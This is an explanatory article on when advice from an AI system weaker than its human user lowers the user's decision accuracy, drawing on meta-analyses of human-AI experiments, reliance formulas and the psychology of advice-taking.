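# When a weaker AI advisor makes a stronger human's decisions worse

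## How a human and an advising AI decide together

In AI-advised decision-making, a software system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. A program may suggest a diagnosis to a physician, or estimate for a court how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. One reason to leave the decision to a person is that a person, unlike a program, can be held legally accountable for it. Another is regulation such as the European AI Act, which calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*).

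Psychologists who study advice call the person who makes the final decision the *judge* and whoever gives the recommendation the *advisor*. A judge might be a nurse or a recruiter. A judge and an AI form a *pair* when the judge sees the AI's recommendation before deciding. The same kind of person deciding the same kind of case without a recommendation is *unaided*.

In some experiments, people who receive advice decide less accurately than comparable people who receive none. This outcome is called *impairment*. It needs explaining when the judge is, on average, more accurate than the AI, because the judge can ignore bad advice, which should then do no harm, and the occasional good piece of advice should help.

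*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. This decision-maker could always keep the human's answer or always take the AI's, so the best policy cannot score below the better of the two parties working alone. Real people can do worse than that. If weak advice lowers accuracy, the cause must be how people use the advice or something the model leaves out, such as the time and attention that reading it takes.

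### Three scores

Testing whether advice helps requires scores for the human alone, the AI alone, and the pair on comparable cases. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) included only experiments that reported all three, and distinguished two standards. *Augmentation* means the pair does better than the human alone. *Complementarity*, which they call synergy, means the pair does better than either the human or the AI alone.

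One experiment illustrates the difference. It used the same design on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and people advised by the AI reached 69%. The advice helped them, but letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, and people advised by the AI reached 90%, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

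In the bird task, the two standards are the same test. When the human is stronger than the AI, a pair that outscores the human working alone also outscores the AI working alone. A pair with a weaker advisor therefore can't achieve the kind of partial success seen with the hotel reviews.

Leaving out any of the three scores can mislead. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians worked through written cases, and the advisor was a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians with conventional reference sources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The trial therefore shows augmentation but no sign of complementarity, though without the AI's own score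 it would look like a plain success for collaboration.

The unaided score matters just as much, because people and AI sometimes make the same errors independently, and only an unaided comparison can separate those errors from ones the advice caused. In the simulation trial *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 assisted consultations, and in 29 of those 51 (57%) the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. In other consultations, the AI ran in the background where physicians could not see its output, and they made the same error as the AI in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

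### Where the gains and losses come from

A human choosing between two options, such as tumour or no tumour, may form a view before seeing an AI's advice. If the human keeps that view whenever the AI agrees with it, as Berger and colleagues assume, the advice can change the decision only when the two disagree. Because there are only two options, exactly one of the human and the AI is right whenever they disagree.

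Two kinds of disagreement matter. In some cases the human is wrong and the AI right, and the share of all cases that fall here is the *room for gain*. In others the human is right and the AI wrong, and their share is the *room for loss*. The judge accepts some of the opposing advice in each group, so:

change in accuracy = (room for gain × rate of accepting right advice) − (room for loss × rate of accepting wrong advice)

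Both rates cover only cases where the human and the AI disagree. Berger and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for the pair's total accuracy, but simplify it by assuming that the human's errors and the AI's are independent. The line above holds without that assumption.

The two shares have a fixed relation to each other. The AI's accuracy consists of the cases that both parties get right plus the room for gain. The human's accuracy consists of the same shared cases plus the room for loss. Subtract the second from the first and the shared cases drop out, which leaves

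room for gain − room for loss = AI accuracy − human accuracy

When the AI is weaker, the right-hand side is negative, so the room for loss is always larger than the room for gain. A judge who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate is therefore certain to lose accuracy. The loss equals that rate multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the judge and the AI. For example, a judge who accepts half of all opposing advice, regardless of its quality, ends up halfway between their original accuracy and the AI's.

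To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose the human is right in 85% of cases and the AI in 70%, with independent errors.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 59.5% | 25.5% (room for loss) |
| Human wrong | 10.5% (room for gain) | 4.5% |

If the judge accepts 30% of opposing advice, whether right or wrong, the pair gains 3.15 points from the right advice and loses 7.65 from the wrong advice, so accuracy falls from 85% to 80.5%. To break even, the judge has to accept right advice at about 2.4 times the rate of wrong advice (25.5 divided by 10.5). A judge who accepts more than 41% of the wrong advice ends below 85% even after accepting all of the right advice.

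Advice could still improve decisions considerably, since a judge who could always tell right advice from wrong would reach 95.5% accuracy. As a first indication of how well real people do this, participants in the ten datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues accepted 34% of right opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice, a ratio of 1.7. In the invented example, those rates would make the human about 1.5 points less accurate than deciding alone.

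When the human and the AI are closer in accuracy, the judge doesn't need to be as good at telling right advice from wrong. In one of the ten datasets, on the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. If their errors are independent, the break-even ratio is only 1.4.

Independence is a convenient assumption and often a doubtful one, since a blurred image is hard for everybody. Keep the accuracies at 85% and 70% but let the AI fail on every case that the human fails on. The room for gain is then zero, the room for loss is 15%, and no amount of skill in using the advice can make it pay. If instead the two never fail on the same case, the shares are 15% and 30% and the required ratio drops to 2. Two systems with identical accuracy can thus be very different advisors, and the one worth having errs where its user does not. (Judges may also overlook the overlap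 and treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, which is *correlation neglect*.)

All of this relies on knowing what the human thought first. In many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start, so the human may never form a separate view, or may form one that is pulled toward the visible answer, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Researchers then see only whether the final decision agrees with the AI, and agreement is a poor measure of acceptance because the human may have reached the same answer without the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants in one condition gave a first answer before seeing any advice. Those first answers already matched the advice 89% of the time when it was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong.

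### Overreliance, underreliance and discrimination

The two acceptance rates correspond to the usual terms for misused advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on advice, defines *overreliance* as accepting wrong advice and *underreliance* as rejecting right advice. One judge can easily do both, like the judge in the invented example, who accepts 30% of the wrong advice and rejects 70% of the right advice.

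The human and the AI disagree in 36% of cases, and the AI is right in 29% of those disagreements, so a flawless judge would accept 29% of opposing advice. The judge who loses 4.5 points accepts 30%, which is almost exactly the right amount. The whole loss comes from accepting the wrong pieces of advice.

This judge lacks *advice discrimination*, the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Guo and colleagues measure this by comparing a real judge with an ideal one who must accept the same share of opposing advice but can choose the most promising instances. The difference between their scores is the discrimination loss. The difference between the ideal judge's score and the best attainable score is the loss from relying on advice too much or too little. Berger and colleagues draw a similar distinction using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell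 two things apart from how readily they say yes. They measure discrimination, which is zero when people accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, and response bias, the general willingness to accept advice.

A judge with a weaker advisor can reduce any loss from bad advice by becoming more sceptical of all the advice, because a judge who accepts none of it gets the unaided score. But this scepticism cannot raise the pair above that score. Schoeffer, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, concludes more generally that if people's acceptance does not depend on whether the advice is correct, we should not expect them to complement the AI.

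Some apparent improvements in how people use advice are only changes in how willing they are to accept it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four conditions with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Between the first condition and the fourth, the share of all trials in which participants followed right advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0%, while the share in which they overrode wrong advice fell from 10.9% to 8.9%. Nearly the same pattern would appear if participants simply agreed with the AI more often, whatever it recommended. Accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. When the advisor is weaker than the person deciding, a uniform rise in acceptance lowers accuracy, so an interface that performs well in tests with a strong AI may do damage with a weak one.

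Discrimination depends partly on the judge's skill. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust their own answer, which would help to explain the bird result. The advisor can also make discrimination easier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) held the AI's accuracy at 66% and varied how well its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. As the separation improved, more participants achieved higher accuracy with the AI than either they or the AI had achieved alone.

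### Weaker on average and wrong on this case

An AI is called weaker because of its average over many cases, but the human decides one case at a time. A weaker AI is right on some cases that the human gets wrong, and a stronger AI still makes errors that can mislead a human who was right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI did much better than the physicians on average. Yet among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%).

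The distinction matters for reading medical experiments because many of them include wrong suggestions on purpose. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. This shows that clinicians accept some wrong advice, but not whether the tool would lower their accuracy in ordinary use. That also depends on how often the tool is wrong when they are right and how often it corrects their mistakes.

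### Where the human is still the stronger party

By 2026 the AI is often better than the human it advises. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when doctors know least about a patient, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. *Science* published the final version in spring 2026, by which time newer models had long overtaken o1.

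An AI can still be the weaker advisor when the human has information it lacks. The emergency comparison used only text, and one of its senior authors, Arjun Manrai, stressed in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that practising physicians also listen to the patient and look at X-rays and heart tracings. A model that does better than doctors on written records might do worse than a doctor at the bedside, but that is an open question that a comparison on records cannot answer.

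Other advisors are weak because they are old or narrow. One dataset in Berger and colleagues' collection uses a simple statistical model that predicts rearrest from a person's age, sex, race, current charge and criminal history. The model is right in 67% of the selected cases. An official who knows much more about the person could do better, although knowing more doesn't guarantee better predictions. Improvements in frontier models don't help an organisation that still uses a model like this.

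A system that is strong overall can be weak on a particular kind of case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on only 46 of 122 items on which it had low confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also examined the statements its model was least sure of, in a fact-checking experiment. Some forms of assistance helped people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. A judge who has learned to trust the AI on hundreds of easy cases also trusts it on difficult ones, where that trust may no longer be deserved.

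## What 106 experiments found about human-AI pairs

The broadest evidence on how often a weaker AI advisor lowers a person's accuracy comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people who were better than the AI at a task improved with its help. But the experiments vary so much that it is probably not rare for a weaker AI to make people's decisions worse.

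### How the meta-analysis works

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases in July 2023 for experiments published since January 2020, then checked the references of the qualifying papers and the papers that cited them. To qualify, a paper had to report the three scores and enough statistics to compare them. The first search produced 5,126 papers, and 74 met the conditions. Many of the 106 experiments had several versions or measured performance in several ways, so together they yielded 370 comparisons, or *effect sizes*. The results are mostly about AI advice, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

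Some experiments measured accuracy, and others measured errors or the time a task took. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores vary from person to person), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If unaided people average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and pairs average 75%, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same 5 points would give a larger g if scores varied less, so g can't be converted back into percentage points without knowing the standard deviation.

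Across all 370 effect sizes, human-AI pairs outperformed humans working alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but they underperformed the better of the human or the AI working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The AI usually helped the person, but giving the whole task to whichever of the two was stronger would usually have worked better.

### Results by who was stronger

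Both averages mix weak advisors with strong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore also divided the effect sizes by who scored higher alone.

| Hedges' g | Human stronger (121 effect sizes) | AI stronger (249 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the better party | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| Pair compared with the human alone | 0.40 | 0.74 |

When the human is stronger, the two rows measure the same thing. The figures still differ slightly, presumably because each comes from a statistical model of all 370 effect sizes, and the two models weight the experiments differently. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the 121 effect sizes separately, both comparisons gave 0.39, with a confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.58 for the comparison with the human alone. That 0.39 is the best single estimate of how much a weaker AI helped the people in these experiments, which was about half as much as a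 stronger AI did.

The paper includes the separate analysis because a reviewer asked for it. The reviewer complained that combining the two situations "masks important information", according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*.

Results varied widely even when the human was stronger than the AI. I² estimates the percentage of variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain. It is 97.7% for the comparison with the better party across the whole collection, and 93.2% for the comparison with the human alone when the human was stronger. When the human was stronger, the true effects have an estimated variance of 0.49, or a standard deviation of 0.7, around an average of 0.39. If they follow a bell curve, about 29% are below zero. This rough calculation suggests that a weaker AI made people perform worse in more than a quarter of the situations studied.

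### Birds, hotel reviews and satellite images

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with the bird and hotel-review tasks from the previous section. The human-AI pairs did better than either the humans or the AI alone on the bird task, but worse than the AI alone on the hotel reviews.

For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker classified 30 hotel reviews, birds or satellite images. The researchers simulated the AI and chose where it would fail. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one difficult group and one of five from another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%, but the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

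Some participants worked alone and some saw the AI's answers. Others saw the answers and, for the ten difficult items, also read a short description of how badly the AI did on that type of item. For birds, they might read that the AI often confuses two particular species.

The pair scores of 90% and 69% appear to come from the people who saw these descriptions. They outscored unaided participants by an estimated margin of about 8 points on birds and 14 points on reviews, which fits the rises from 81% to 90% and from 55% to 69%. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than unaided participants on either task. The best-known example of a weaker AI helping a stronger human therefore depends on telling the human where the AI goes wrong.

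One of the difficult groups in the bird task consisted of red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, on which the AI was right only one time in five. Participants who saw its answers without the descriptions identified these woodpeckers significantly less accurately than people who had no AI. Participants with the same advice did significantly better than people without AI on the 20 ordinary birds, so their overall score combined a gain and a loss.

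Vaccaro and colleagues mention the satellite images but don't discuss the result, which is the closest of the three to the problem of a much weaker advisor. Unaided participants were right about 90% of the time, some 17 points more than the AI. That gap was twice the one in the bird task. Neither form of advice significantly changed their overall accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that such accurate people had little room to improve and could spot the AI's mistakes without being warned. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change of a few points in either direction.

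### Do better judges know when to trust themselves?

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone repeats the paper's hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. By this account, people judged the AI's advice on hotel reviews poorly because they were poor at the task itself.

The formula for changes in accuracy gives a partial check on how well people judged the advice. The AI was 18 points better than people at spotting fake reviews, and the pairs gained 14 points. People who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would have gained as much by accepting 76% of the advice that disagreed with them. If the human's errors and the AI's were independent, people who accepted 60% of such advice when it was right and 40% when it was wrong would also have reached the pairs' accuracy of 69%. The result is therefore equally consistent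 with people who couldn't tell right advice from wrong and people who could do so moderately well but took too little advice.

Participants in the bird task must have told right advice from wrong to some extent, because accepting both at the same rate would have lowered their accuracy. If errors were independent, the AI was right and the participant wrong in about 14% of cases, and the reverse was true in about 22%. To gain 9 points, participants had to accept at least 65% of the right advice in these cases. Even if they accepted all of it, they could have accepted at most 23% of the wrong advice. These limits are approximate because the task had ten species, so a participant could reject both their own wrong answer and the AI's and pick a third. The descriptions helped participants use the advice well, so their skill at recognising birds doesn't explain the whole gain.

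Some of the contrast between the tasks would appear even if people judged advice equally well in both. Suppose that in both tasks people accept 34% of correct advice that contradicts their own answer and 20% of incorrect advice that does, the average rates Berger and colleagues measured. On the bird task, accuracy then rises by 0.4 points, and the pair narrowly beats both the person alone and the AI alone. On hotel reviews, accuracy rises by 8 points, but the pair still ends 10 points behind the AI. Beating both is harder when the AI is stronger, because a cautious person rejects many correct answers that the AI alone would have given.

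Berger and colleagues also have more direct evidence on whether people who are better at a task are better at judging advice. Where the same people had judged cases with and without advice, the researchers divided them into high, middle and low performers by their unaided accuracy. High and low performers showed no systematic differences in how they used the advice, which counts against this idea. All three groups did better with advice than without it. The idea could still be true of differences between tasks, since a picture of a bird may offer more to check an answer against than a hotel review does.

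### How often people accept opposing advice

The acceptance rates come from ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Putting these rates into the formula shows when typical behaviour helps and when it harms.

In the invented example of a human who is 85% accurate and an AI that is 70% accurate, right advice adds 3.6 points to the human's accuracy and wrong advice removes 5.1, which gives the loss of about 1.5 points mentioned earlier. In the ten datasets, the AI was usually more accurate than the human. Only the AI was right in 21% of cases, and only the human was right in 13%. At the same acceptance rates, advice would raise the human's accuracy by about 4.5 points.

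The effect of advice depends on how far the AI lags behind the human. If their errors are independent, a person who is right 85% of the time and accepts advice at these rates breaks even with an AI that is right about 77% of the time. An AI slightly weaker than its user therefore still helps, but one that is 15 points weaker makes the user's decisions worse. This might partly explain why the experiments with stronger humans show an average gain but vary so widely, since that category includes leads of one point as well as thirty.

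All of this assumes that the rates carry over from one advisor to another. People might accept less advice from an AI they know is weak, or they might not notice that it is weak. The ten datasets offer little evidence on this because the AI was, on average, stronger than the people. The book reviews are an exception, since people were slightly more accurate than the AI on them.

Calculating the rates also requires knowing what people thought before they saw the advice, which Berger and colleagues could observe in only six of the ten datasets. For deepfake videos, predictions of rearrest and one set of skin images, participants gave an answer and then revised it after seeing the AI's. For the other skin images and the two colonoscopy datasets, the unaided judgement came from an earlier round, which took place at least two weeks before for the colonoscopies. Some of those doctors may have changed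 their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

In the remaining four datasets, the people who received advice never gave an unaided answer, so Berger and colleagues estimated their acceptance by comparing them with a separate control group. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI on a case but only 30% of the advised group did, they inferred that a quarter of the potential disagreement had turned into acceptance. When the advised group disagreed with the AI more than the control group did, Berger and colleagues recorded zero acceptance instead of a negative number. This removes chance movements away from the AI's answer but keeps many of those toward it, which can make people seem more receptive than they were. The book reviews, where the human was stronger than the AI, are among these four datasets, so their acceptance rates are inferred.

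Berger and colleagues estimated that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points on cases where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, the net gain was about 3 points. This is less than the 4.5 points implied by the acceptance rates, so the 1.5-point loss in the invented example is also a rough figure.

### Biases in the averages

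Sorting experiments by who scored higher introduces a bias, because the human's measured score is partly luck. For example, people and the AI might both have a true accuracy of 75% on a task, with advice raising people to 78%. If the unaided group happens to score 79%, the experiment is counted as one where a weaker AI made a stronger human worse. The unaided group's luck both moves the experiment into the human-stronger category and gives the pair a higher score to beat. The bias therefore makes weaker advisors look less helpful than they are, mainly in experiments where people and the AI are close in accuracy. It also exaggerates how much a stronger AI helps people.

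Selective publication probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Vaccaro and colleagues found that less precise experiments tended to report larger gains over humans alone, a typical sign that researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Vaccaro and colleagues did not adjust the estimates for this, partly because the available methods can overcorrect. We can't tell from these data which bias is larger, so the estimate of 0.39 could be too low or too high.

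Another reason for caution is that 164 of the 370 effect sizes come from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Their gain over working alone (0.62) did not differ significantly from that of other participants (0.66). But results from crowdworkers who are better than an AI at naming birds are weak evidence about specialists with years of training. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble how organisations use AI.

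Average performance can also be the wrong thing to measure. Another reviewer of the paper argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they worry about rare, serious errors, which barely affect an average. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that a human may be worth keeping for this reason even if the AI is better on average. Similarly, a human with a weaker advisor could make fewer mistakes overall and still miss more of the cases that matter most.

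### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference in the pooled experiments, although it might be expected to help if people lose accuracy because they can't tell right advice from wrong. Pairs beat humans alone by 0.62 when the AI explained its answers and by 0.65 when it did not. The advantage was 0.59 when people saw the AI's confidence and 0.66 when they didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give these features less attention and instead study task types and the division of labour.

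That advice may have been premature, because participants rarely had a chance to learn how useful the explanations were. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers. In the typical study, participants had one session, with a median of 30 cases and no practice, and never learned the correct answers. Only ten studies included conditions in which they did.

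Pairs fell short of the better party by 0.31 when people received explanations without feedback, but exceeded it by 0.30 when they received both. Feedback could plausibly help by letting people learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers. But the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways that explain the result.

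### Newer experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro and colleagues ended their search in June 2023, before most experiments with generative AI, which writes text or produces images. Results were already changing by then. Pairs trailed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.56 in experiments from 2020 and by 0.47 in those from 2021, but were roughly level with it in 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the later experiments show no overall effect in either direction. The pairs' gain over humans alone showed no such trend.

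*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the same team's self-updating successor, for which AI agents searched for experiments that used generative AI, read the papers and extracted the results. The October 2026 edition contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. As before, pairs did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35, although only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

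The clear gain that the 2024 analysis found for stronger humans is missing here, though this is not evidence that weaker generative AI makes people perform worse on average. In the experiments that measured all three scores (human alone, AI alone and the pair), pairs beat humans alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). In another change from the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone (p = 0.002).

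These comparisons are exploratory, and experiments that differ in one respect often differ in others. For example, the experiments that provided explanations might also have used better AI systems. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the 2024 estimate for stronger humans came mostly from older kinds of AI, so an organisation whose staff outperform its chatbot shouldn't count on the same gain.

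## How people weigh advice from a less accurate advisor

Psychologists were studying how people use advice long before AI systems gave any, and they mostly asked people to estimate numbers, such as a date, a distance or a sales forecast. With a number, the judge can move part of the way toward the advice, which isn't possible in a choice between tumour and no tumour. Moving part of the way can make the judge more accurate even when the advisor is much less accurate than the judge. It makes the judge less accurate when the advisor's errors are too large or when the two make the same errors, and the judge also loses accuracy by replacing their own answer with the advisor's.

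### The judge-advisor experiment

In 1995 Sniezek and Buckley introduced the *judge-advisor system*, an experimental set-up for studying these two roles. Treffenstädt (2017) recounts in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that earlier research on groups had mostly looked at equal partners, while research on individuals had left other people out. Neither covered a manager who hears an expert's opinion and then decides alone.

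*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports a typical experiment. Thirty students first estimated the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then went through the questions again, and the computer showed them their own first estimate next to an advisor's, drawn at random from the answers of earlier participants. The students typed a final estimate, which could be their old one, the advisor's or any other year. They weren't told the correct answers during the experiment, but they earned a small bonus for every estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

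Because the first estimate is on record, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In Yaniv's sample question, the first estimate is 1905 and the advice is 1830. A student who then settles on 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. The weight is 0 if the student ignores the advice and 1 if the student adopts it.

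The canal opened in 1869, so the student's answer was 36 years too late and the advisor's was 39 years too early, yet the final answer was only 16 years off. Going halfway would have reduced the error to a year and a half. The advisor was slightly less accurate than the student but still very useful, because their answers lay on opposite sides of the truth. Researchers call this bracketing, and independent errors make it more likely, according to *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*. When both answers are too late or both too early, moving toward the less accurate one increases the error.

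The average weight comes out slightly too high because some people move away from the advice, and researchers usually score this as zero instead of as a negative weight. This hardly mattered in Yaniv's experiment, because more than 95% of the final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice.

### Why people favour their own estimates

Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half. Half would have been about right, because the advisors were similar students and, if anything, slightly more accurate. Their average error was 49.6 years, against 56.1 for the students they advised. Psychologists call this habit *egocentric discounting*, which means giving one's own view more weight than its accuracy deserves. Harvey and Fischer had similarly found in 1997 that people moved 20–30% of the way toward an advisor's estimate. Yaniv and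 Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, then made the habit part of a theory of advice. Their participants noticed the difference between good and poor advice but discounted both.

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the advisor's. A student who dated the canal to 1905 may remember why, but sees no reasons for the advisor's answer of 1830. People who know more can also think of more support for their own answer, which would explain why the better-informed half of the students gave the advice a weight of only 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half.

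Other researchers think that people overrate their own judgement. An older idea is that people start from their first estimate and don't move far enough from it, but Treffenstädt notes that studies comparing the explanations have found more support for the other two. Yaniv also doubts that people stick to their answers to look consistent, since the students worked in private and didn't have to justify anything. People seem to know how to average. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, but averaged when they combined other people's estimates.

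*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends the habit of discounting advice as one people bring from ordinary life, where trusting others too readily can have very bad consequences. A judge with a weaker advisor has a simpler reason to discount the advice, because they should give their own view more weight. The question is then whether people discount the advice enough.

The better-informed half of Yaniv's students come closest to this situation. Their average error was 46.3 years, slightly smaller than the advisors' 49.6, and it fell to 38.9 after they saw the advice. In his second experiment, the better-informed half started with an error of 35.4 years, so they were probably much more accurate than most of their advisors. Their error still fell after they saw the advice, but only to 33.2.

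One reason may be that they listened less when the advice was far from their own answer. The computer in this experiment chose advice that was near the student's first estimate, at a middling distance or far away, and the better-informed students gave it weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17, respectively. The less-informed students showed no such decline. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, later found in six experiments that weight follows a curve as distance grows, so Yaniv's steady decline does not always hold. Still, people who know a subject have some protection against wildly wrong advice, though less against moderately wrong advice.

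### Advisors with a poor reputation

In a meta-analysis of 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, participants moved 39% of the way toward the advice on average. They moved 48% of the way when the researchers presented the advisor as good (an expert, for example), 37% when the description was neutral, and 32% when the researchers presented the advisor as poor. People thus give an advisor described as poor only slightly less weight than one described neutrally.

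The 32% figure comes from only 24 of the datasets and may be slightly too high because of selective publication. One standard correction lowers it to 29%.

How the advisor was described predicted the weight people gave the advice better than any other factor in the analysis, while the judge's age, sex and culture made no detectable difference. It is less clear whether the advice's actual accuracy also mattered, because the researchers could establish it for only about a third of the results. A flattering description of a weak AI system can therefore do damage by itself. Cabrera and colleagues gave their participants a flattering description of the AI.

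The weight people give to advice also depends on the kind of question. When they did not know how good an advisor was, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as the future price of a share. An advisor therefore has more influence on questions where its mistakes are harder to notice.

### How inaccurate an advisor can be before it does harm

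Moving 32% of the way toward a poor advisor may be sensible or reckless, depending on how poor the advisor is. The limit is easy to derive under the assumptions that Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, use in their model. Neither the judge nor the advisor is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Inaccuracy is the *error variance*, the average of the squared errors. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, then

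final variance = (1 − w)² × judge's variance + w² × advisor's variance

The advice helps if this is smaller than the judge's own variance. Since 1 − (1 − w)² equals w × (2 − w), the condition becomes

advisor's variance / judge's variance < (2 − w) / w

At a weight of 0.32, the right-hand side is 5.25. Variance is the square of the typical error, so the advisor's typical error can be up to 2.3 times the judge's (the square root of 5.25) before the advice does harm. For example, a forecaster who is usually off by 10% can benefit from software that is usually off by 20%.

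The limit depends heavily on whether the judge's and advisor's errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the final variance has an extra term, 2 × w × (1 − w) × correlation × judge's typical error × advisor's typical error. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit at a weight of 0.32 drops from 2.3 to about 1.5 times the judge's typical error. The table gives the limits for other weights in the same units.

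| Weight given to the advice | Limit if errors are independent | Limit if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (Yaniv's students) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.32 (advisor presented as poor) | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.48 (advisor presented as good) | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 (plain averaging) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1.00 (adopting the advice) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every advisor also has an ideal weight, and a judge can give the advice up to twice that weight before the final estimate becomes less accurate than the judge's own. This is because the final estimate's variance follows a parabola as the weight rises. It equals the judge's own variance at zero weight, falls to its lowest point at the ideal weight, and by symmetry returns to the judge's variance at twice the ideal.

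If an advisor's typical error is twice the judge's and their errors are independent, the ideal weight on the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or 0.20. This weight reduces the judge's typical error by 11%, and a weight of 0.32 still reduces it by 7%. Averaging the two estimates increases the error by 12%, and adopting the advice outright doubles it. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the ideal weight is zero, and any positive weight increases the judge's error.

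Small departures from the ideal weight make little difference. Yaniv calculated that his students gave advice 0.17 too little weight on average, but adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced their final errors by only another 3–6%.

Real advisors often break the assumptions. A human and a program that work from the same sales history will tend to miss the same turning points, which moves them toward the right-hand column of the table. If the program's forecasts are always too high but the human is unbiased, the problem is less serious than it seems, because the bias adds to the program's average squared error and the same limits apply to the total. If both are biased in the same direction, their biases can't cancel.

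### Yes-or-no decisions and the habit of choosing

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to order a biopsy, the judge either keeps their own answer or takes the advisor's, so the weight on the advice in any one case is 0 or 1. Taking the advisor's answer does harm unless the advisor is at least as accurate as the judge. Moving 32% of the way toward an advisor's number is much safer than accepting 32% of opposing diagnoses, though both look like the same degree of trust, because averaging lets errors cancel without requiring the judge to know which answer is worse.

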